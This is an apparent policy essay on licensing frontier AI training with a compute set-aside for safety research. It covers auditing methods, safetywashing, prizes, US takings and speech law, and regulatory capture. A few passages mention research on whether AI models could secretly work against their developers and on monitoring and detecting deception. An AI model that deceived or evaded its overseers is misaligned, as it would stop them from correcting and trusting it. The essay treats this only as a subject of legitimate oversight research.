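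Tax authorities have long dealt with companies that relabel ordinary spending as research. China cut its corporate tax rate from 25% to 15% for qualifying companies whose research spending exceeded a certain share of their sales, a rule much like a set-aside. Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, estimated that relabeling accounted for 24.2% of the research companies reported. Many companies reported just enough research spending to qualify, and their administrative expenses dropped at that threshold.

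A compute licensor could look for the same pattern of safety compute just above the required share and a matching fall in some other category. But an honest developer that moved chips from product training to safety research would produce similar figures, so the pattern is only a reason to examine the jobs themselves. To do that, the licensor would need a way to decide what the jobs were for.

### Work that improves safety and capability together

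Training on human feedback is the standard example of work that is hard to classify, because it improves products as well as safety. Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than 100 times its size.

The Superalignment team's main project raised the same problem. The team wanted to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast amounts of compute. Such a system could probably also do research on making AI more capable. Even if OpenAI had spent the full 20% on this project, an auditor would have had to decide how much of it counted as safety research.

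A license would also need to distinguish safety research from running safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its compute costs. If a developer monitored everything it did at that rate, 100 units of other work would need 20 units of monitoring, or almost 17% of the new total. The developer could then meet a 15% set-aside without doing any safety research, unless the license counted only work on improving safeguards.

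A licensor could classify work by its purpose, its subject or its effect. Only the researchers know the purpose, and they may have several. The subject is easier to check, but almost any run can include a safety experiment. The effect matters most, but it may not be clear for years, and measuring it requires tests that separate safety from capability.

Many safety tests don't clearly separate safety from general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues (2024) collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar skills. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 75% of the variation and served as each model's capability score. They then calculated how closely the models' capability ranking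 matched their ranking on each safety test. On this scale, 100% means the same order, zero means no relation and −100% means the reverse order.

Tests of moral judgment and of resistance to common misconceptions had correlations of around 80%. For calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, the correlation was above 90% under one common measure and about 20% under another. More capable models did worse on some tests. For example, they knew more that would help someone build a weapon, and they tended to behave less ethically in text-based games.

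A developer could therefore train a larger model, see it score higher on several safety tests and call the training run safety research. The study recommends that safety researchers report how strongly their tests correlate with capability and concentrate on problems that greater capability does not solve.

This advice is useful to a licensor, with some reservations. A test with a high correlation can still be useful, since people benefit from truthful models whatever made them truthful. A low correlation isn't enough to show that a test is good, because a test that measured nothing would also have a correlation near zero. The correlations also describe differences among models that existed in 2024, so they cannot show why one particular method worked.

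A better use of such data is to check whether safety improved more than the rise in capability would predict. Suppose a 10-point rise in capability usually comes with an 8-point rise on a safety test. If a model trained with a developer's method gains 12 points on the test while its capability rises by 10, the method may explain the extra 4 or so points.

Measurement was still limited in 2026. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note that the available data are mostly capability benchmarks, which may not reveal whether automation speeds up capability research more than safety research, and they propose metrics to track this. In Anthropic's study of automated researchers, a method failed if it clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but there was no matching limit on improving them. That makes sense for finding useful repairs, but a licensor checking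 whether safety is gaining on capability would have to measure changes in both directions.

### How to check

The available methods provide different kinds of evidence and were at very different stages of development in 2025 and 2026.

| Method | Readiness | What it can establish | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud usage logs | In daily use for billing | How many chips a customer used, and for how long | What the work was for |
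| Audits inside the company | Pilots of broad access in 2026 | What teams received and which experiments they ran | What the company would have done anyway |
| Research plans filed in advance | Routine in medicine, voluntary in AI | What the developer intended before it saw the results | Whether it followed the plan |
| Published results | Common but selective | The subject and quality of the work | Total compute |
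| Chips that meter use or require a license | Designs and some components | How much computation particular chips did | Whether it made anything safer |

Cloud logs are the easiest place to start. At 40% of their peak speed, H100 chips would need about 350 million chip-hours to perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or nearly 40,000 chips running for a year. A cloud company can confirm the hours from its billing records. But at 20% of peak speed, the chips would perform half as much computation in the same hours, so the license must either count chip-hours or require a record of the share of peak speed the chips reached.

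Developers that own their data centers keep the logs themselves. Their scheduling software can record which team started each job, but the company chooses the labels, so an auditor would need to compare them with the code.

### What an auditor could have found at OpenAI

An auditor who could see both OpenAI's quarterly budgets and the Superalignment team's refused compute requests would probably have noticed the shortfall within months. Outsiders instead learned of it from people who risked their jobs or their equity by talking. Under OpenAI's separation agreements at the time, departing staff could lose their equity if they criticized the company.

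In November 2026 OpenAI let outside assessors work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can see some of the same material as OpenAI's researchers, including partly trained models, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

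This is much deeper access than a licensor could get from usage logs, but none of the announced assignments is to measure how much compute goes to safety research. Apollo, for example, is sending six people for four months to study whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. METR is examining alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

Goodfire's assignment also illustrates the classification problem. Its researchers will study the internal workings of models during training to check the models' alignment and help with debugging. Fixing a fault they find may make a model safer, more capable or both.

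The terms of access would limit a compute audit as well. Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist for this kind of assessment, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

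Zvi explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Under that rule, an assessor who heard from researchers that managers kept refusing their requests for chips could not report this on their word alone. The assessor could disclose that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited the conclusions. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, though not just because a finding is unfavorable.

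A licensor controls something the developer needs, so it could demand better terms. The most important terms for a compute audit would be direct access to budgets and job records, private interviews with staff, and legal protection for employees who report a shortfall.

### Plans, publications and metering chips

A developer could file a research plan before each large safety experiment, stating the question, the method, the expected compute and the results that would count against its hypothesis. This would make it harder to relabel a finished product run as research.

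Medicine offers some evidence that registration matters. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, studied large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the trials published before 2000, 17 of 30 showed a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards, when researchers had to declare their main outcome in a public registry before the trial. Other changes in medicine may have contributed. The drawback of registration for AI is that exploratory research often changes direction, so the licensor should let developers amend a plan as long as the original stays on file.

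Published results allow a rough check on the amount of compute used, as well as on the quality of the work. Training a language model takes about six FLOP per weight for each token of training data. A model with 10 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP, so a developer that claimed to have used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have to account for more than 8,000 such runs, or for a few much larger ones.

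But a good paper is weak evidence that a team got the compute it was promised. In December 2023 the Superalignment team published experiments in which a less powerful model supervised a more powerful one. The team looked productive from its publications, but Kahn's source said that a shortage of compute was holding back its more ambitious ideas.

Companies also do not always publish when the law requires it. In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that sponsors reported on time in only 41% of the trials covered by an American disclosure law. A license condition would need a deadline and an enforced penalty for missing it.

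Hardware could eventually make the compute figures more reliable. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* discusses chips that would report how much computation a job used, and perhaps which data and training methods, without exposing the model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes sealing each chip in an enclosure with a small processor that can observe everything going in and out. The processor would sign statements about the work, and software would combine the statements from many chips into one claim about the whole job. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secret signing key.

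If a developer registered an experiment's code in advance as part of a research plan, such chips could confirm that they ran that code and how much computation it took. Somebody would still have to read the code and judge whether the experiment was about safety, because the same reinforcement learning program can train a more honest model or a more profitable one, depending on what it rewards.

Several parts of this technology already exist. In early 2025 some AI chips could encrypt their work and confirm which software they were running, but they could not yet do this for jobs spread over many chips, as frontier training requires. Engineers also have to protect the devices against tampering by well-funded attackers, including governments, and make them work in many kinds of data center without leaking trade secrets. The 2025 proposal expresses confidence that some version is feasible but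 predicts that early ones will be less secure and handle only simpler rules. As far as is publicly known, developers in 2026 were still training on chips without such devices.

A chip that requires a signed license is better suited to vetoing AI development than steering it. It can stop a developer from exceeding its allowance for commercial training, but it cannot make the developer use the rest of its compute for safety research. Older chips without meters would stay in service for years, so the licensor would need an inventory of them before it could treat the metered total as complete.

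### Paying for compute or for results

All of these checks measure inputs, and a rule based on inputs favors compute-heavy research over efficient research. The repairs that Anthropic's automated researchers found would count for almost nothing under such a rule, because they took so little compute. A developer that used its full set-aside on a badly designed experiment would still fully comply.

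The licensor could instead pay for results, for example with a prize for the first method that reliably detects a certain kind of deception. This would remove the need to check how much compute the winner used or how the company labeled the work. The licensor would need a test for success and would have to announce the target early enough to avoid rewarding a method some developer already had.

A prize also makes researchers bear the risk of failure. If an attempt costs $10 million and has a 20% chance of success, the prize must be at least $50 million to make the attempt worthwhile. The expected cost to the licensor is the same $10 million it would have paid for the compute, but a university group may be unable to afford four failures for every success, while a frontier developer can. Large prizes may therefore favor the companies that already have the most compute.

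With its pledge, OpenAI also set a goal of solving the alignment of superintelligent systems within four years, but it did not say how anyone would recognize a solution. No licensor could write a test for that today, so a prize for solving the whole problem would either go unclaimed or reward work that falls far short.

Narrower targets can go out of date. The Inverse Scaling Prize, launched in 2022, offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Such tasks interest safety researchers because more capability does not seem to fix the failures. The organizers gave 11 entries the lowest of three awards and gave no higher awards. Wei, Kim, Tay and colleagues then tested the 11 tasks on a larger model than the organizers had used, in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022). Performance kept getting worse on only four tasks and recovered on six.

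To divide the risk, the licensor could credit compute at two milestones, part when a developer completes a registered experiment, whatever it finds, and the rest when an independent group reproduces the result. Developers would then have no reason to hide disappointing findings, and they would get only partial credit for wasted compute.

The right mix of rewarding results and checking compute use depends on how well researchers can measure the problem. If a failure has reliable tests, as flattery and made-up facts do, the licensor can reward results and largely ignore how the compute was used. It has to support the search itself for failures that nobody has yet observed or learned to measure, by accepting evidence of effort and relying on experts to judge whether the effort was serious.

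## Legal limits, capture and the licensor's competence

A licensor that relies on experts to judge a developer's research needs a lot of discretion. American courts limit what officials may demand in return for a permit, and critics of licensing doubt that any agency would use that discretion well.

### What officials may ask for in return for a permit

The closest American cases concern building permits. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. An official who wanted a strip of land could try to avoid paying by withholding a building permit until the owner gave up the strip. The Supreme Court has developed a test to prevent this.

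In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), state officials would let a couple build a beach house only if the public could walk across their land along the shore. The officials said they were worried the house would block the view of the ocean from the road. The Supreme Court found that a path for people already on the beach did nothing for that view, so the condition had no real connection to the harm.

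In *Dolan v. City of Tigard*, a store owner who wanted to expand had to give up land for flood control and a path for cyclists and pedestrians. The U.S. Supreme Court (1994) accepted that both demands were connected to the project but also required "rough proportionality". Officials don't need an exact calculation, but they must determine that each demand fits the project's impact in nature and extent. The city had only asserted that the path could offset some of the extra traffic, and the Court required it to support that claim with numbers.

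In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the test to demands for money. A Florida landowner wanted to build on 3.7 acres of wetland and offered to keep another 11 acres undeveloped. Officials told him to shrink the project to one acre or pay for improvements to public wetlands several miles away. He refused, and they denied the permit. The Court also held that the test applies even when officials deny a permit because the owner won't accept their terms.

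The U.S. Supreme Court's *Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (2024) extended the test to conditions set by legislatures. A California county had charged George Sheetz $23,420 for traffic improvements before he could put a small prefabricated home on his land. To show what kind of condition goes too far, the justices described a planning commission that grants a permit only if the owner hosts its annual holiday party. The owner might well agree because the permit matters more to them than avoiding the party, but the party has nothing to do with land use.

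### Applying the test to a 10% set-aside

No court has applied this test to compute. A developer could use it to challenge a set-aside, but it is unclear whether the challenge would succeed.

As Justice Sotomayor noted in *Sheetz*, the test applies only if the government would have to pay for the same demand outside the permit process. This makes the form of the set-aside important:

- If a developer does the research on its own chips, the government takes nothing from it directly. Courts usually treat such rules as restrictions on use and uphold them unless they destroy too much of the property's value.
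- If the developer pays into a research fund, a court would have to decide whether the payment is tied to particular property. *Koontz* depended on the "direct link" between the demand and one piece of land. In an earlier case, five justices had concluded that a general duty to pay money is not a taking.
- If the developer must give outside researchers time on its chips, the demand looks more like a taking.

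The best precedent for the last arrangement is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins. To stabilize prices, the Department of Agriculture required growers to hand over part of their crop in some years. According to SCOTUSblog, the Court held that the government must pay for the raisins and cannot make growers give them up as a condition of selling the rest. The case summary *Takings Clause* quotes the Court as explaining that selling produce is "not a special governmental benefit" and that raisins "are not dangerous pesticides".

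The pesticide remark refers to *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the Court let the government disclose data that a company had submitted to register a pesticide, because the company knew the terms when it applied. A licensor would argue that frontier training is dangerous enough to resemble selling pesticides. A developer would reply that it is only running its own chips in its own building. If the licensor won that argument, *Monsanto* would also support a requirement to publish safety research, as long as developers knew about it before they applied.

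If the test does apply, a licensor that may refuse a run because people could lose control of the model can easily connect research on control to that danger. Research on data privacy would fail the test unless the licensing law also covered privacy. Research on systems several generations away would be harder to defend, since it might do little about the risks of the model in question.

Proportionality is the biggest problem for a flat 10% requirement. Nobody can calculate the risk of a training run, and a round number makes it look as if officials did not try. If past projects showed that research equal to 6% of a run's compute was enough to deal with the risks of a certain kind of model, the licensor would have to justify the remaining 4% on other grounds.

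Officials might be able to use a schedule instead of assessing each project separately. The Supreme Court left this question open in *Sheetz*. Justice Gorsuch thought the same standard should apply whether a condition affects one property or many, while Justice Kavanaugh stressed that the Court had not prohibited fees based on reasonable formulas. When the case returned to California, the appeals court upheld the fee in July 2025 (Manatt, *Even Under the Nollan/Dolan Test, the Court of Appeal Holds Development Fees*). The county had based its formula on traffic studies, growth projections and the number of trips each type of building generates.

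That ruling is weak support for a licensor. *Sheetz after Sheetz* (Hodges, 2026) reports that California's highest court removed the ruling's value as precedent and that the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case again. Hodges's organization, the Pacific Legal Foundation, represented Sheetz, and he considers the ruling too lenient. He also cites a California case, still a precedent, in which the court struck down a rule making new development pay for traffic improvements beyond its own impact. An AI developer could similarly object to funding research on dangers that its competitors create.

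The set-aside that is easiest to defend in court may also add the least research. A set-aside calculated as a percentage of the licensed run is clearly tied to the project under review, but it added no research in the earlier example. Using a percentage of annual compute instead added a lot, but that total includes chips that serve customers and have little to do with the run.

A licensor could reduce the legal risk in several ways. It could publish a schedule that sets higher rates for large, autonomous systems than for narrow ones, and base each rate on studies of the research such systems need. It could also offer a choice, since the Court said in *Koontz* that a single lawful alternative is enough. That alternative must allow the same project, so an offer to approve a smaller model would not count. Congress could avoid the question by taxing compute and spending the money on safety research,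 because courts do not treat ordinary taxes as takings.

The majority in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) wrote that health and safety inspections required for a permit or license should easily pass the test, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *A New Test Or Merely A New Name For Some Regulatory Takings?*. A licensor could therefore demand audits more confidently than it could demand compute.

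Privacy and trade secrets still limit what the auditors may collect. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) suggests that monitoring built into chips should record only limited information, such as snapshots of the weights or whether a run exceeds a threshold, and not the training data. That may be enough to enforce a veto, but checking that a run was safety research requires more intrusive inspections.

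### Speech, statutes and export fees

Some license conditions also affect free speech. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect the algorithms that developers write and discuss, but probably not a model's weights, which instruct a machine rather than inform a person. They rely partly on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, in which Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a license to share his encryption program. The courts sided with him, but the decision isn't binding precedent, and it concerned academic work that he wanted to publish and teach.

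Mark and Scher think courts would probably allow a regime that requires approval for training and release. Procedure would matter a great deal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a quick decision by officials and prompt review by a judge. An AI licensor that could delay an application indefinitely would be open to the same objection if a court found that the application involved protected speech.

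Steering creates further speech problems. Requiring a developer to publish its findings compels speech, and forbidding it to publish dangerous ones restrains speech in advance. Mark and Scher explain that courts presume such bans unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Officials also cannot dictate what researchers conclude. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required organizations to adopt a policy opposing prostitution to receive federal money for fighting AIDS. A licensor faces less legal risk if it tells developers which questions to study but not what to conclude.

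American officials would need a new law to run such a regime. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that the doctrine applies to approval regulation. A directive licensor should also ask Congress to authorize the research condition explicitly. The Florida statute in *Koontz* allowed reasonable conditions "necessary to assure" that construction would not harm water resources. Similar wording in an AI law would clearly cover security for the licensed model but might not cover research for the whole industry.

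The law should also state what rights a licensed developer has. A license that a company relies on can count as property under the Constitution's guarantee of due process, so officials may have to hold a hearing before they withdraw it. Having to hold a hearing makes withdrawal slower and less useful as a threat.

Charging for permission, as with the 25% fee on H200 sales to China, raises different objections. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for processing export license applications. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo rather than on the port services exporters used. The H200 fee is open to the same objection because it is a share of sales revenue.

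The government could respond that chipmakers accepted the terms, or that it collects the money as a tariff when the chips pass through the United States. A court may never settle the matter, because Nvidia and AMD want the sales and have little reason to sue. These two prohibitions would affect an export license that required a cash payment for safety research, but not a license to train a model in the United States, since that involves no export.

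European Union law applies a broader test, under which a measure must be suitable for its aim, go no further than necessary and impose a burden that is reasonable for the benefit. The test covers all kinds of conditions, whether or not they take property, but judges usually give lawmakers considerable freedom in complex technical matters. In *Libert* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice said that a Flemish rule making some property developers contribute to social housing in return for permits could be lawful if the national court found it necessary and appropriate. A 10% set-aside might have a better chance under this test than under the American one, because the licensor could point to the needs of society as a whole.

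### Large developers may welcome a license

Even a lawful license could protect the largest companies from competition. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, argue that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models, and that this could make AI more dangerous. If thousands of applications use the same model, one security flaw exposes all of them. If employers all screen candidates with the same model, someone it wrongly rejects may be unable to find a job anywhere. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have academics, companies and nonprofits build and test advanced models.

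Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, adds that established companies can absorb the cost of approval more easily than start-ups. This depends on whether the cost is fixed or scales with the project. A fixed application cost of $20 million would add 20% to a $100 million project but only 1% to a $2 billion one. A 10% set-aside is more even-handed, since it would cost the smaller developer $10 million and the larger one $200 million.

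A set-aside still helps companies that already do safety research. If a large developer already spends 4% of its compute on this work, a 10% requirement adds six percentage points, while a newcomer with no safety team has to add all ten. The licensor could let newcomers reach the full rate over several years.

The licensor could also set the licensing threshold high, so that only companies that can already spend billions need to apply. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this would gain a few years at most, because training would become cheaper and too many developers to police could then reach the same capabilities. If the licensor lowered the threshold in response, smaller and smaller companies would have to bear the cost of applying.

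In September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions from antitrust law while lobbying for new regulation. He warned that this could be "moat digging", Mondaq reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently asked for a narrow exemption so that competitors could coordinate on safety.

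Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, but a rule can benefit both the public and the companies that ask for it. A more useful test is how the rule would affect a new competitor. A public board that collected contributions and chose research projects would also give companies fewer reasons to negotiate with one another in private.

### Why license duties wear away

Capture is also a danger after a license is granted. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) draws on Tom Wheeler's experience as chair of the FCC from 2013 to 2017. The commission oversees more than three million licenses to use radio frequencies. Broadcast licenses were originally meant to prevent interference and to promote competition, fairness and a variety of voices. At the industry's urging, officials gradually weakened or dropped many of the public duties attached to them. Wheeler concludes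 that licensing made license holders rich and that they used their wealth to gain political power.

This weakens the case for steering. Rules against interference protect broadcasters from one another, so broadcasters had a reason to keep them, but duties to serve the public cost them money, as safety research costs developers money. A licensor should expect developers to defend rules that keep out reckless competitors and to work steadily against the set-aside.

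A license for a single training run may be less prone to this than a broadcast license, because the developer has to apply again for its next model. But an agency that deals with the same few companies every year may become too close to them.

Wheeler proposes that a new federal agency enforce standards for everyone's AI, without limiting the market to license holders. He compares this with the FCC's technical standards for any device that emits radio signals, including a talking Elmo toy. Such standards would cover freely available models that a license for large training runs would miss, but they would not produce much safety research.

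### Too much power in one place

In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objects to giving any one body control over such a general technology. He doubts that a single licensor could understand the whole range of risks, and he expects it to face political pressure from both the AI industry and groups opposed to AI. He prefers transparency rules, government testing for national security risks, and a network of private organizations that inspect developers and verify their safety claims.

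Private inspectors would spread power more widely, and they might have better technical skills than a government agency. But if developers choose and pay them, inspectors have a reason to be lenient. Credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave high ratings to mortgage securities whose sellers were paying them. A public body would probably have to approve the inspectors and rotate them among companies. It would still have to decide what happens when a company fails an inspection.

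Officials can have considerable power over AI without a licensing law, as in 2026, when the US government influenced the release of several models. A statute that defined the licensor's powers could leave officials with less freedom than they had under those informal arrangements.

### Whether officials can judge safety

Lyons, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, doubts that a government can certify the safety of a model that responds to a nearly unlimited range of inputs. If developers cannot eliminate their own models' errors, officials are unlikely to do better, and their approval may give the public false confidence. Lyons would rely on companies' knowledge of their models, their reputations and the threat of lawsuits. He cites Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos from the public after its own tests.

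A license can show only that the developer met a stated standard of evidence, not that the model is safe, and the licensor should describe it that way. Lawsuits are a limited alternative because they come after the harm, and a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns. The decision to withhold Mythos shows what one cautious company did, but licensing has to cover less cautious ones.

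A licensor would still need much more expertise than governments usually have. Smith (2024) notes in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that most machine learning experts work in industry and universities. He considers several options for an American licensor. The Commerce Department already runs export controls and has experience with AI testing. The Energy Department has supercomputers and technical staff at its national laboratories, and it has experience handling nuclear secrets. Congress could also create a new agency.

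Steering makes the shortage of expertise worse, since choosing a research agenda also requires officials to understand work that nobody has proposed yet.

### How directive powers raise the stakes

Companies lobby harder when officials can grant them more. Each percentage point of a set-aside would cost Anthropic about $400 million a year at its late-2026 rate of spending on compute. A company would gladly pay lobbyists a few million dollars to lower its rate by a point or to have some of its product work count as safety research.

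Discretion also makes favoritism harder to detect. An applicant rejected despite meeting a published standard can point to the standard, but a licensor that sends research money to a friend's laboratory or ranks one company's plan above another's can always cite scientific judgment. Merit awards have this problem even when the judges are honest.

A licensor that chooses the wrong research agenda can misdirect the whole industry. Suppose five developers choose their own approaches to a safety problem, and each independently has a 30% chance of choosing the one that will work. The chance that all five miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Now suppose a licensor makes everyone follow one approach and has a 60% chance of choosing correctly, twice that of any single developer. The chance that nobody works on the right approach still rises to 40%.

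The difference would be smaller if developers tended to copy one another. Directing them all to the right approach would also bring more people and chips to it. But early in a field, when experts disagree about what will work, a licensor should avoid prescribing methods. It can require research on a problem such as deception and let developers choose how to study it.

### The errors of a licensor that can only refuse

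Limiting the licensor to a veto would reduce these dangers, but officials with only a veto are biased toward using it. The victims of a harmful approval are easy to identify, while people who would have benefited from something the officials blocked may never know.

The FDA's history is a clear example. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, held up approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. President Kennedy gave her a medal, which she deserved, but officials are rarely honored for approving a good drug a year early. In the 1980s AIDS patients had to protest to get the agency to speed up access to experimental treatments. Congress recognized a similar problem in nuclear power in 2024, when it told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the technology's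 benefits.

An AI licensor with only a veto might refuse too many projects, including safety experiments that need a large model. Some extra caution is justified if a mistake could be irreversible. But officials would get no credit for research they made possible, so they would have little reason to look for ways to approve a project.

Directive powers could partly correct this bias. An official who can add conditions has an option besides refusing a risky run or accepting it as filed. If the licensor also has to report how much useful safety research its conditions produced, the official's record depends on that research as well as on avoiding disasters.

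### Choices that limit discretion

Applicants can hold officials to published criteria. The criteria should state what counts as safety research, how the licensor sets the rate and when it may grant exceptions. Companies will design their work around the criteria, so the licensor should revise them regularly and publish its evidence for each change. El Dorado County neglected a similar duty under California law, which required it to explain every five years why it still needed certain development fees. After a court found that it had not done so for several funds, the county agreed to refund about $9.5 million, according to Hodges.

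Officials should also publish written reasons for each decision, including approvals, so that competitors and the public can see whether similar applicants were treated similarly. The licensor could first remove trade secrets and details that would help an attacker.

A developer needs a fast appeal, because winning a case two years later helps little when models become outdated within months. A panel of technical experts could review the evidence within a few weeks, and a court could decide legal questions. Deadlines for the licensor are useful but risky. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines had more safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed the data. For dangerous models, a missed deadline should trigger a review by the appeal panel rather than automatic approval.

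Fixed, staggered terms for the licensor's leaders would make it harder for a new government to replace them all at once. In the United States this protection may be weak, because the Supreme Court has since 2020 narrowed Congress's power to shield agency heads from dismissal.

Independent panels should choose the research that a pooled fund supports. The US National Institutes of Health asks outside scientists to score proposals, and separates the staff who organize the scoring from those who manage the grants. AI panels would have more trouble finding members without a conflict of interest, since so many experts work for the developers or hope to. To reduce the risk of everyone following the same mistaken approach, panels could include experts from related fields and reserve part of the money for proposals on which members strongly disagree.

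The body that approves training runs should not control this fund. If it received 10% of the compute it licensed, each approval would increase its budget. The United States has twice had to separate such conflicting roles. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, partly because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department broke up an agency that had leased offshore areas, collected the revenue and enforced safety rules. An AI licensor could check that a developer had paid its contribution and leave the spending to another body.

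All of this requires capable staff. Smith recommends that the licensor hire its own experts in machine learning, cybersecurity and computer engineering and give them enough compute for experiments. Leading AI companies pay far more than the ordinary federal salary scale, but Congress could let the licensor pay above that scale, as it does for the Securities and Exchange Commission and the main banking regulators. The licensor could bar staff from joining a licensee for a year or two after they leave, but a long ban would discourage many of the people it most needs to hire.
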